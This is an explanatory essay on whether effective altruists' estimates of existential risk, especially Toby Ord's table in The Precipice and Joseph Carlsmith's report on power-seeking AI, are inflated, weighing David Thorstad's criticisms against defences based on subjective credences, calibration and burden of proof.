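# Are existential risk estimates inflated? How effective altruist researchers defended their figures

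## The risk figures and the charge that they are inflated

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, such as an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or an irreversible dystopia. Many of the best-known estimates of the probability of such events come from researchers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with limited money and time. Donors who accept these estimates may fund work on engineered pandemics or artificial intelligence ahead of work on malaria.

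Academic critics think several of these figures are far too high. The most persistent critic, the philosopher David Thorstad, argues that some exceed any reasonable estimate by orders of magnitude and that the researchers who produced them have offered too little evidence. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so estimates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 differ by three orders of magnitude.

The risk figures are credences, which are degrees of belief stated as probabilities. Human extinction has never happened, so researchers can't calculate its probability from past cases the way an insurer can with house fires. A figure such as 1 in 6 is its author's degree of belief that the event will happen, after weighing the indirect evidence.

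### Ord's table

The figures that critics discuss most come from *The Precipice* (2020), a book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Ord gave his personal estimate of the chance that each of several dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
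| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural events | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Total | 1 in 6 | about 17% |

"Unaligned" AI roughly means AI that pursues goals that conflict with human values. The "other" row covers dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments.

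If the risks are independent, the rows combine to about 18%, close to Ord's stated total. The top four rows account for nearly all of it, and without them the total drops to about 1 in 300. If critics showed that the climate figure was a thousand times too high, the 1 in 6 would therefore barely change. The same correction to the AI figure would cut it by more than half.

Ord warned readers against treating the numbers as fully objective, and wrote that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". That range spans about one order of magnitude, and Ord said the table was meant to convey the right order of magnitude. His total also assumes that humanity will take serious steps to protect itself. He would roughly double it if humanity carried on with business as usual.

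MichaelA (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, called the book excellent and moved his own views towards Ord's, but thought the caveat too narrow. He suspected that uncertainty about whole orders of magnitude remains appropriate after a decade of study. He pointed out that a risk Ord puts at 1 in 10 could be a hundred or a million times lower, but not a hundred times higher, because no probability exceeds 1. Any very large error in Ord's highest estimates must therefore be an overestimate. MichaelA also found it unclear which events the AI row includes: an AI system that seizes power, a malicious person who uses an obedient system, or a slow drift into a future that people would not endorse. If Ord meant only the first, his estimate for all AI catastrophes combined should be above 1 in 10.

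The other disputed figure comes from Joseph Carlsmith's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six premises to estimate about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, and later raised the estimate to more than 10%.

### Thorstad's position

Thorstad began his criticism while at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which was close to the effective altruism movement. According to his CV, he was a postdoctoral fellow there from July 2020 to August 2023, then became an assistant professor of philosophy at Vanderbilt University. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was a major funder of the institute. It recommended roughly $3.1 million over five years in February 2018, $2.3 million in August 2022, $2.5 million in February 2023 and $3.1 million in two later grants, for a total of about $11.0 million,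 not counting a June 2021 award. The institute closed at the end of July 2025.

The same foundation thus supported both Carlsmith's report and the institute where Thorstad began to dispute it. In *Luke Kemp and I just published a paper which criticises existential risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer had urged effective altruists to "actively fund critical work" after she and Kemp faulted the field for lacking a rigorous method. In Thorstad's case, a leading funder was already doing so, at least indirectly.

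Thorstad's blog, now called *Reflective Altruism*, dates from the winter of 2022–23. In *Blog update*, Thorstad (2023) explained that he shares or is sympathetic to much of the philosophy behind the movement's concern with extinction, including consequentialism (the view that the results of acts determine whether they are right) and maximising expected value. But he is sceptical that existential risk is currently high. In a comment under the post, he agreed that even a 1% chance of extinction this century should be "life-alteringly frightening" on many moral views, including his own. Pointing out how bad extinction would be is therefore not enough to answer him, since he accepts that and disputes the probability.

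Thorstad makes most of this argument in his series of posts "Exaggerating the risks". He began with climate change, then moved to Carlsmith's report and then to biological risks. He concluded that estimates of existential risk can be inflated by orders of magnitude, that the evidence behind them is sometimes very slim, and that concern moves towards the risks that are hardest to examine, which he calls a "regression to the inscrutable".

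Climate change is useful to him here mainly because outsiders can compare an estimate of the risk with a large body of research, though it adds little to Ord's total. Outsiders can't check the estimates in the top rows of the table this way. Ord himself wrote of AI that "it is the most speculative case for a major risk in this book".

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, noticed the same pattern and drew a milder conclusion. In *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, he observed that the existential risk community worries more about dangers that are harder to analyse. A person who first hears of a possible threat might reasonably give it a credence of 10%. Garfinkel suggested that greater clarity would make that person less worried in about nine cases out of ten, but that some threats never become clearer.

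Suppose, for example, that two threats are each initially estimated at 10%, and that thorough study would lower either estimate to 1% nine times out of ten. For 10% to have been the right starting estimate, study must raise it to 91% in the remaining case, because 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 91% = 10%. If researchers can study only one of the threats, its estimate will most likely fall to 1% while the other stays at 10%. The unstudied threat is then rated ten times as high, even though no one has learned anything about it or reasoned badly.

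That somewhat weakens the third lesson. The pattern is a good reason not to treat Ord's ranking as a finding about which dangers are greatest. It does not establish that the estimates in the top rows are too high, since someone who cannot study a threat also cannot rule out the bad case. Garfinkel's defence does, however, depend on the initial 10% being reasonable.

### The level, evidence and method charges

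Critics of the figures make several accusations that are easy to run together. The level charge is that a figure is far higher than the true or reasonable one. Thorstad makes it against Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, called this "a very high number" and set it against the work of the biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, many of whose estimates are orders of magnitude lower than those of leading effective altruists. (He speaks of risk "by 2100", where Ord's hundred years run to about 2120. The difference is too small to matter when the quarrel is over factors of ten.)

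The evidence charge is that a figure has too little argument or data to support it, whether or not the figure is correct. Thorstad's criticism of Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics is an example. In the relevant pages of *The Precipice*, Thorstad found several reasons to think the risk small, such as the fossil record and Europe's recovery from the Black Death, but no argument for 1 in 10,000 rather than one in a million or one in a billion. He also objected that Ord had given only one sentence to the idea that states might build a pathogen that threatens all of humanity, but added that this "isn't to say that Ord's claim here is false".

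The method charge is that the way people produce the figures pushes them upward. In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, the blogger titotal (2026) applied to these estimates the optimizer's curse, the tendency to overestimate whichever item comes top in a ranking of noisy estimates. Suppose threat A has a true probability of 0.25% and threat B one of 1%. An assessor puts A at 2%, eight times too high, and B at 1.1%, which is nearly right. A now tops the list because of the error. Large random errors and a habit of focusing on the top of the list are enough to cause this, even if the assessor is unbiased.

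Evidence for one charge may not support another. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that forecasts of extinction from AI are "far too unreliable to be useful" to policymakers. Their argument is close to the evidence charge and does not imply that the forecasts are too high, because an unreliable forecast may be too low. The method charge does imply an upward bias, but to establish the level charge a critic must also show that the bias is large and that the forecasters did not correct for it.

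The argument from thin evidence to inflated risk figures depends on a low prior. A prior is the credence a person holds before considering the evidence in question. In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Thorstad (2025) applied this argument to the main claims behind the case for working on the far future, including the claim that near-term risk is high. He argued that these claims are implausible at the outset, so they deserve a low prior, and that their supporters have not offered enough evidence to move a reasonable person far from it. He concluded that credence in these claims should stay low.

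The first step, choosing a starting probability, strongly affects the final estimate. Under Bayes' rule, a person multiplies the odds on a claim by the strength of the evidence, meaning how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Someone who starts at 1 in a million needs evidence with a strength of about 34,000 to reach Ord's 1 in 30. Someone who starts at 1 in 10 needs no supporting evidence, and will fall below 1 in 30 only after seeing contrary evidence with a strength of more than three. If both instead see weak supporting evidence, with a strength of ten, the first moves to 1 in 100,000 and the second to 53%.

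The two sides start from different initial estimates. According to *Summary of The Precipice (1 of 4)*, Ord begins with an initial impression of a risk's size, rather than treating the risk as negligible until strong scientific evidence shows otherwise. Garfinkel had the impression that some people who worry about AI start near 50%, while others, including him, start low and raise their estimate only if given arguments for doing so. He added that it is unclear how to set the prior in such a case, which partly explains why estimates of AI risk differ so widely.

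### A separate claim about the value of reducing risk

Thorstad also argues, in his best-known papers on existential risk, that effective altruists overstate the value of reducing it. This claim is about what a reduction would achieve. It does not depend on the three charges, and in one respect it is in tension with them.

He explained it on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog with a simple model in which each century of human life has value *v* and carries the same extinction risk *r*. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is *v* + *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + …, which sums to *v*/*r*. A project that cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*. The project's expected value is the product of the two, *f* × *v*, which does not depend on *r*. Even eliminating this century's risk entirely would add only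 the value of one century.

In a second version, each century is worth more than the last by a fixed amount. The value of the same project is then *fv*/*r*, so a higher risk makes it worth less. Halving the risk is worth 3*v* if the risk is 1 in 6 per century, and 300*v* if it is 1 in 600, because at the higher risk humanity would probably not survive many more centuries even if it survived this one. Thorstad (2022) concluded in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that, across a range of assumptions, pessimism about risk tends to weaken the case for working on it, unless the danger will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad (2023) added in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that calculations of this value often make mistakes such as ignoring background risk, the chance that some other catastrophe strikes after the project has averted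 the one it targets.

Proving Ord's 1 in 6 estimate correct would therefore not refute this claim, and could even strengthen it. Similarly, an argument that the future may hold vast numbers of people concerns how valuable survival is and gives no reason to think extinction is likely.

### What counts as a direct reply

In a direct reply, a defender disputes the charge. To answer the level charge, the defender gives a reason to think that the reasonable figure is not far below the published one. To answer the evidence charge, the defender supplies the missing argument or data, or shows that the author had already given enough. To answer the method charge, the defender shows that the procedure does not push figures upward, or that the people who used it corrected for this. In an indirect reply, the defender grants the charge, if only for the sake of argument, and argues that something else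 matters.

Thorstad makes much the same distinction. He objects to what he calls the nontrivial probability gambit, in which someone answers a demand for evidence by assigning the disputed claim a small probability and pointing out that a small probability is enough. His example is the philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, who wrote that "even just a 1% chance of extremely high stakes" makes the stakes high in expectation. That may well be true, but it adds no evidence for the 1%, so it is an indirect reply to the charge about evidence.

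In a post on pandemics, Thorstad wrote that nobody believes 10,000 repetitions of COVID-19 would include an existential catastrophe. A commenter objected that repetitions of one fairly mild pandemic are the wrong comparison, because Ord's figure of 1 in 10,000 concerns natural pandemics in general, some of which might kill more than half of the people they infect. If the objection is right, this step in Thorstad's case fails, but that does not establish Ord's figure.

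An indirect reply can be sound, and it may settle what a donor or a government should do, but it leaves the figure as open to criticism as before. The same argument can be a direct reply to one charge and an indirect reply to another. For example, new data on laboratory accidents would bear on the charge about evidence, but would not show that a ranking of threats is free of the optimizer's curse.

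### Where the exchange took place

Little of this argument has appeared in academic journals. Thorstad published papers on the value of reducing risk in *Philosophy and Public Affairs* and *Ethics*, and a paper against the singularity hypothesis (the idea that AI will improve itself at an accelerating pace until it far surpasses humans) in *Philosophical Studies*, according to the Global Priorities Institute's publication list. But his criticism of Ord's and Carlsmith's figures is mostly on his blog. Defenders have answered in posts and comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and in the review documents around Carlsmith's report. Some of the longer replies, such as *Extinction risk and longtermism* and *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, are more about the value of reducing risk than about whether the risk figures are inflated.

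Thorstad has kept some distance from the forum. When a reader asked why he did not publish his posts there, he replied in the comments on his *Blog update* that he is not an effective altruist and needs to be careful about which readers he answers to. Other people have posted his essays there instead. In an October 2025 interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, he said he was frustrated at being asked to respond to forum posts and chat messages when he wanted serious, peer-reviewed papers. The complaint is partly fair, but it also applies to his own side, since "Exaggerating the risks" has not passed peer review.

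Some people within the movement think its institutions should have done more to respond. In May 2025 David Mathers asked whether any leading organisation or thinker had given something like an official answer, in a forum post titled *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*. He wrote that there was little point in soliciting serious criticism if people then mostly ignored it. Elsewhere on the forum he called it "disturbing" how far leading organisations seemed to have ignored Thorstad's work, though he added that Thorstad tends to push points in his own favour a bit far. His May question was about the value of reducing risk and the size of the future population, not Ord's table.

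One commenter under Mathers's question, who knows Thorstad well, gave a different explanation. The commenter held that every important argument in Thorstad's papers on these subjects had been refuted before he wrote it, and that readers who knew the literature saw nothing new to answer. As an example, the commenter cited Thorstad's paper on how many decisions the far future should govern, saying that he never addresses the existing case for donating to asteroid monitoring. Other participants disputed this at length. The commenter had also emailed Thorstad an objection to another paper and followed up three months later, but heard only that he had been too busy to consider it.

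## The reply that the figures are honest subjective credences

Many defenders of Ord's and Carlsmith's figures answer that critics have misunderstood what kind of statement the figures are. The reply runs as follows:

1. A figure such as 1 in 6 reports how strongly its author believes that the event will happen.
2. A number conveys this more clearly than a word such as "plausible" or "significant".
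3. The author told readers that the figure was personal and rough.
4. So a critic who calls the figure unscientific, because no measurement or model lies behind it, has missed its purpose.

The third premise is true of both authors. Ord attached such caveats to his table. Carlsmith called the 5% his "current, highly-unstable, subjective estimate" in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, which announced his work. In the report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he said he was assigning subjective probabilities to "imprecisely operationalized claims", meaning claims with no exact test of whether they have come true.

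Ord's remark that each estimate could be off by a factor of three may also be about his own beliefs. A commenter on *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* took it to mean that new information could well move Ord that far, but probably not further. The commenter added that a figure correctly rounded to the nearest power of ten can be off by at most the square root of ten, which is roughly three. Such rounding fits Ord's estimates of 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, but not those of 1 in 30 and 1 in 50.

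The second premise appears in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Open Philanthropy's instructions to the reviewers of Carlsmith's report. The document asked for "a loose sense of your epistemic relationship to the claim in question", and explained that even rough probabilities were preferable to words like "plausible", "unlikely" and "significant risk". The blogger Scott Alexander defended this practice in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He pointed out that reaching Pluto by 2050 and reaching the Andromeda galaxy by 2050 are both "very unlikely", yet the second would require overturning known physics. Percentages separate such cases without a long list of adverbs whose meanings everyone would have to agree on.

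In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave an example that seems to count against this. They reported that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by considering herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. People attach different meanings to the same number. But the example also supports Alexander, because if Khan had said only that she was optimistic, nobody would have learned that she meant 15%.

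Two people who both say 5% may still hold different beliefs if the event is not clearly defined. One of Carlsmith's reviewers found it hard to assign a probability to the report's central claim, that AI systems will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, because it was unclear which outcomes would count. The reviewer asked about a world run by computer emulations of human minds. Carlsmith replied that the answer depended partly on whether the emulations are human, and that a takeover through voluntary trade, which most people would have rejected on reflection, was an edge case.

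Even so, the first three premises are largely right, and they answer the objection that only repeatable events, such as coin tosses, can have probabilities. That objection comes from a strict form of frequentism, which defines probability by how often something happens in a long run of cases. *Understanding Subjective Probabilities*, another defence of the practice, opens with an imaginary exchange in which Alice gives an event a 20% chance and Bob answers that she just made the number up. Bob may be a strict frequentist, but few of the critics discussed here are. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that nothing is wrong in principle with giving probabilities to unique events. Thorstad is broadly sympathetic to Bayesianism, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief.

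### Sincerity, calibration and warrant

A credence can be judged by its sincerity, calibration and warrant. It is sincere if the person who states it actually holds it. A person's credences are well calibrated if they match how often the claims come true. For example, about a tenth of the claims they give a 10% chance should come true. A credence is warranted to the extent that evidence and argument support it.

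Suppose a homeowner says there is a 1 in 6 chance that his house will burn down this year, while an insurer's records show a fire in 1 of every 2,000 similar houses. The homeowner may be sincere, but if he has no special information, his figure is unwarranted, and people who make such claims will see far fewer fires than they expect. If he has just found scorched wiring behind a wall, a high figure may be warranted. A neighbour who picks 1 in 2,000 because that number is on a raffle ticket matches the insurer by chance, and the neighbour's figure is no more warranted than the homeowner's was before he found the wiring.

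The reply about honest credences shows that the researchers believe their figures. The level charge is that the figures are far too high. If dangers that researchers put at 1 in 30 come about once in 30,000 times, the researchers are badly calibrated, however sincere they were. The evidence charge is about whether the figures are justified, and a sincere belief can still be unjustified. Neither Thorstad's criticism nor Narayanan and Kapoor's depends on Ord secretly believing a lower number, so proof that he doesn't would not answer them.

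Alexander's own defence leads to the same distinction. He compares a fair coin with a coin that is biased in an unknown direction. The probability of heads is 50% for both, although an observer knows much more about the first. He concludes that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much information lies behind it, and that anyone who wants to know how much there is "can ask".

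This is a good answer to someone who thinks that stating 10% is a pretence of knowledge. But it also makes the evidence charge a fair one to raise, since critics who demand the argument behind 1 in 30 are doing what Alexander invites them to do. On AI, he says that a reader who wants to know why the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gives a 20% chance of catastrophe should read what Bengio has written. If Bengio's writing contains a strong argument, that argument answers the evidence charge, and calling the 20% a credence adds nothing to it.

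The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses one set of terms, such as "likely", for the probability of an outcome and another for confidence in the finding, which reflects the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. Ord's and Carlsmith's caveats give some information about confidence. A column of confidence ratings in Ord's table would have made it harder to read his 1 in 10 for AI as the same sort of estimate as his 1 in 10,000 for asteroids and other natural events.

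### Why survival hardly tests the figures

People normally judge a forecaster's calibration by the record of past predictions. Alexander gives the example of Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters. He writes that when its members give an event a 17% chance, it happens about 17% of the time. A forecast from people with that record deserves trust even if they cannot fully explain it.

Forecasters of existential catastrophe cannot build such a record. Suppose one gives it a probability of 1 in 6 this century, and another gives it practically zero. If the century passes safely, the first gave that outcome a probability of 5/6 and the second about 1, so the evidence favours the second by only 1.2 to 1. Someone who had trusted the two equally would now favour the second by 55% to 45%. If the risk stayed constant, it would take thirteen safe centuries to favour the second by ten to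 one. With Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, it would take 68.

A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence than survival, favouring an estimate of 1 in 6 over one in a million by about 167,000 to 1. But if the catastrophe were extinction, nobody would be left to check the estimates. Defenders therefore can't point to a confirmed forecast, though humanity's survival over the next few decades wouldn't refute their figures either.

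The commenter who discussed Ord's factor of three drew the same conclusion, and suggested testing his calibration on other events in the hope that it carries over. That would help, but going from ordinary forecasts to existential ones is a large extrapolation. SJ Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox noted that superforecasters, people with a proven record on short-term questions, were significantly less accurate when they looked more than twelve months ahead. They also suggested betting markets on related events that humanity would survive, such as a terrorist group detonating a nuclear weapon. Such events would test part of the reasoning behind a risk figure, but not the estimate of how likely a disaster is to be unrecoverable.

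### Rigour against accessibility

If calibration is so hard to test, it matters more whether the estimates are well justified, and critics had complained about this before Ord's book was published. Tonn and Stiefel (2013) wrote that researchers and commissions considered the risk of human extinction high, but that none of their estimates came from a rigorous method suited to the task.

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) surveyed the field again in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, collecting 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard and informally rating the methods behind them. About 45% of their sources, including all those on AI, relied at least partly on subjective opinion, without direct reference to a specific model, data or analytical argument.

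| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's subjective opinion | Low/Medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Simple models and extrapolation from data | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Averaged opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured expert panels and training | High/Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |

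Accessibility here means how easily a small research group could use the method, and utility means how useful the results are for policy and communication. The Delphi technique is one way to run a structured panel. Experts give estimates, read an anonymous summary of one another's reasons, then revise their estimates.

The low marks for individual opinion support the evidence charge, but the second row is awkward for critics. Thorstad compared Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics with lower estimates by Millett and Snyder-Beattie. Beard and colleagues class those estimates as simple models, which they rate no higher for rigour than individual opinion. Two teams that used the same simple model to estimate the danger of a pandemic from laboratory research on influenza got results that differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. A critic who prefers the modelled figure to Ord's credence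 must therefore defend the model's assumptions, since being calculated isn't enough to make a figure better than a person's judgement.

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) replied in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. He reviewed the same ten methods and found that those that are easier to use tend to give worse results. He also thought that decision-makers only sometimes need the probability, and that analysts should start from the decisions people face.

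Baum separated the probability of an initial event from the probability that the event would then be bad enough to cross the threshold for catastrophe. A single credence combines the two without showing either. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of nuclear war this century at 10%, and the chance that such a war would cause an existential catastrophe at 1%. The product is 1 in 1,000, the same as Ord's figure for nuclear war. A critic who thinks the first number is ten times too low and the second a hundred times too high would arrive at 1 in 10,000, and readers could see where the critic and the researcher disagree.

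Baum's trade-off could be used to defend quick estimates, since a researcher surveying every existential risk in one book can't run a full expert panel on each. *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), by Beard and colleagues, accepted the trade-off but answered that the field could easily improve on both counts. Their original review had noted that a few hours of training with free tools can teach most people to judge their own uncertainty reliably, yet few researchers who made such estimates reported having had any. It also suggested that researchers write out their assumptions and say how much each piece of evidence had moved them. The reviewers suspected that the main obstacle was concern for reputation, since an author who admits uncertainty seems less credible and one who shows the reasoning gives others something to attack.

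Beard and colleagues have the stronger argument here, because the cost of a large study does not excuse leaving out a page of reasoning. Their account of subjective probability requires anyone who states one to give reasons, so that others can challenge or update it. Carlsmith went a long way towards meeting that standard by dividing his argument into premises, giving each a probability, and letting reviewers dispute them one at a time. His figure is therefore easier to criticise than most of Ord's, and to that extent better supported. This has nothing to do with his sincerity, since he could have stated 5% just as sincerely without giving any reasons.

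### Are the figures too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasts of extinction from AI cannot be good enough for governments to use, however carefully they are made. They say a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with three kinds of estimate. An inductive estimate rests on similar past cases, but no past case is similar enough to losing control of a superintelligent machine. A deductive estimate rests on a trusted theory. Astronomers can combine physics with records of thousands of small impacts to estimate how often large asteroids strike, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and governance. The third kind is a subjective estimate, and Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". In their view, a subjective estimate still needs a basis in past cases or theory, and forecasters who call their estimates subjective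 are only avoiding having to explain that basis.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which treats existential risk from AI as a serious concern, largely agrees with them on the facts. It describes p(doom), the popular name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, as a subjective assessment with no standard method of calculation.

The disagreement among forecasters also supports Narayanan and Kapoor. They cite a late 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less, a difference of at least 48 times. Most of the participants were presumably sincere, but estimates that far apart can't all be nearly right.

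Narayanan and Kapoor think a good record on other questions can't show which forecasters to believe. In their thought experiment, two forecasters answer separate sets of questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%. This habit affects the second forecaster's score only on the hundredth of questions where the true probability is under 1%, and only slightly even there, so luck affects the scores far more. By Narayanan and Kapoor's calculation, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably who is better under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another. They conclude that a habit of overestimating rare events is "empirically undetectable".

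That is too strong. The huge numbers arise because nearly all the questions in the test are about fairly likely events. Suppose instead that a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, whereas if 1% were right, the chance of that would be only about 5%. A few hundred short-term questions about very unlikely events could therefore show that a forecaster overrates them by orders of magnitude. But this test does not answer Narayanan and Kapoor's second objection, that someone who is good at judging rare events next year may have no skill at judging extinction from AI.

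They also object only to the use of these forecasts in public policy, because a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they could accept. They say the forecasts may still help companies and other private decision-makers. A donor choosing between malaria and AI safety charities is a private decision-maker, so most of the decisions that effective altruists make with Ord's table fall outside this objection.

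A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised what is probably the best objection to its policy argument, that the uncertainty also counts against their own claims. They say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and the reader asked how they can know this if nobody can estimate that risk. They could answer that a person can tell whether a policy raises or lowers a risk without knowing how large the risk is. For example, removing smoke alarms makes a house more dangerous, whatever the chance of a fire. But the effect of restrictions on AI is much harder to judge, and Narayanan and Kapoor have no past cases or theory for it either. They also recommend policies that would be helpful even if the risk is negligible. The reader replied that governments should then check whether the same policies would be helpful if the risk is high.

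Alexander also argues that officials will ask experts how worried to be whether or not anyone writes down a number, and that an expert who isn't allowed to say 5% will have to say something vaguer. The podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* disputes each of his five arguments, though it doesn't defend frequentism. Still, the two sides are closer than their titles suggest on what a government should demand. Narayanan and Kapoor want each forecast to come with a clear account of the process and evidence behind it, so that policymakers can decide whether it is well enough supported to meet their standards. They don't want forecasters to stop publishing.

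### May a critic decline to give a number?

Defenders who publish their own credences often expect critics to do the same, but Thorstad generally gives none in his academic papers. He explained why in an Effective Altruism Forum comment that discussed the time of perils hypothesis, the idea that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level for a very long time if humanity survives the next few centuries. He wrote that he gives no probability for it because "I don't take myself to have given adequate grounds for a probability assignment", and that referees would rightly make him remove one. He added that readers start from very different priors, so he would rather call the arguments inconclusive and let readers decide how far to lower their credence.

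He added that academic readers "don't care a whit for what I think", and that almost all of his academic readers are more sceptical than he is of many of the claims he criticises. An editor at one philosophy journal rejected one of his papers partly out of worry that even criticising the arguments might lend them legitimacy. He therefore gains little by telling such readers that a hypothesis is very improbable.

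His practice is at least consistent. He asks Ord for the grounds behind a number, and leaves out his own numbers where he thinks he lacks grounds. He did give a probability, 0.00002%, when Open Philanthropy asked him for one as a reviewer of Carlsmith's report.

A critic can make the evidence charge without offering a rival figure, just as an auditor can find that a company's books don't support its stated profit without knowing the true profit. The level charge, however, implies a ceiling: anyone who says that Ord's 1 in 30 is at least two orders of magnitude too high implies that the reasonable figure is no more than 1 in 3,000. The critic need not give an exact estimate, but must argue for that ceiling.

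A critic who wants to change how people spend money also needs to do more than call the arguments for the time of perils hypothesis inconclusive. Suppose a project is worth one unit if the hypothesis is false and a million units if it is true. Its expected value is about 10,000 units at a credence of 1%, but barely more than one unit at a credence of one in a billion. A reader could hold either credence and still call the arguments inconclusive. Thorstad is entitled to leave that choice to the readers of a philosophy paper, but he has not yet given a donor whose credence is 1% a reason to lower it.

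## The reply that the burden of proof lies on optimists

Thorstad leaves readers to decide how low their credence should be. Some defenders answer that optimists owe more than that. Spelled out, their reply has four steps:

1. Humanity is developing technologies, such as AI more capable than people, that it has never lived with before.
2. Nobody has shown that humanity will survive them.
3. On a matter this serious, anyone who says that things will be fine must show it.
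4. So a substantial estimate of the risk stands until an optimist refutes it.

Most critics could accept the first two steps. The third is a problem because "must show it" can mean three things. It can be a rule about who has to supply an argument in a discussion. It can be a claim about priors, that the reasonable credence is already high before anyone looks at the detailed evidence. Or it can be a rule for action, that a company must demonstrate that its product is safe before releasing it. Only the claim about priors bears directly on the conclusion, which is about the size of the risk.

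### Showing safety before acting

The rule for action is the easiest to defend. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a well-known example, the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in AI experiments. Its signatories wanted safety protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The phrase comes from criminal trials. A jury that thinks a defendant is 80% likely to be guilty should acquit, but the acquittal doesn't mean the defendant is probably innocent. Similarly, an AI system could fail the letter's test because it had a 1% chance of causing disaster, and failing would not make that chance higher.

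The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, explained why such a rule can be reasonable. Hospitals treat many false alarms as possible heart attacks because missing a real one is so dangerous, while courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is so bad. When one error would be worse than the other, the side risking it should bear a heavier burden of proof. Price used this principle against the editors of *Nature*, who had urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. In his view, they needed an extremely strong case before setting the concern aside, and did not have one.

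Price's hospital example also shows that the rule implies little about probability. Doctors who admit a hundred people with chest pain know that most of them aren't having a heart attack. They would be seriously mistaken to treat their caution as evidence that all hundred were.

The same is true of the standard Price suggested for AI. He estimated that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and offered that rate as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the species. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 is a million times this limit. A critic's estimate of 1 in 100,000 would be 10,000 times lower than Ord's but still 100 times the limit. Both Ord and the critic would have to place the burden of proof on developers, so placing it there doesn't help determine whose estimate is nearer the truth. Price accepted this, and wrote that he was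 not taking a side on the issues.

The burden of proof is hard to apply even as a rule for action. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh pointed out that a precautionary rule gives different answers for a single decision and a long series of them. Suppose a regulator forbids any step with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, and a company releases 1,000 slightly better systems that each add a risk of 1 in 100,000. Every release passes, but together they carry a risk of about 1%. The company and the regulator could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether the company had met its burden.

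### Who owes an argument?

Ordinarily, anyone who makes a claim is expected to argue for it, so Ord must defend his estimate of 1 in 10 and anyone who asserts one in a million must defend that. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) instead began with a short argument for doom: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then asked how humanity might escape. AI might hit a technical barrier, people might ban it, powerful systems might have goals that leave humanity alone, or people might reliably catch and disable the dangerous ones. Vredenburgh thought this approach had the advantage of shifting the burden of proof onto those who are confident of survival.

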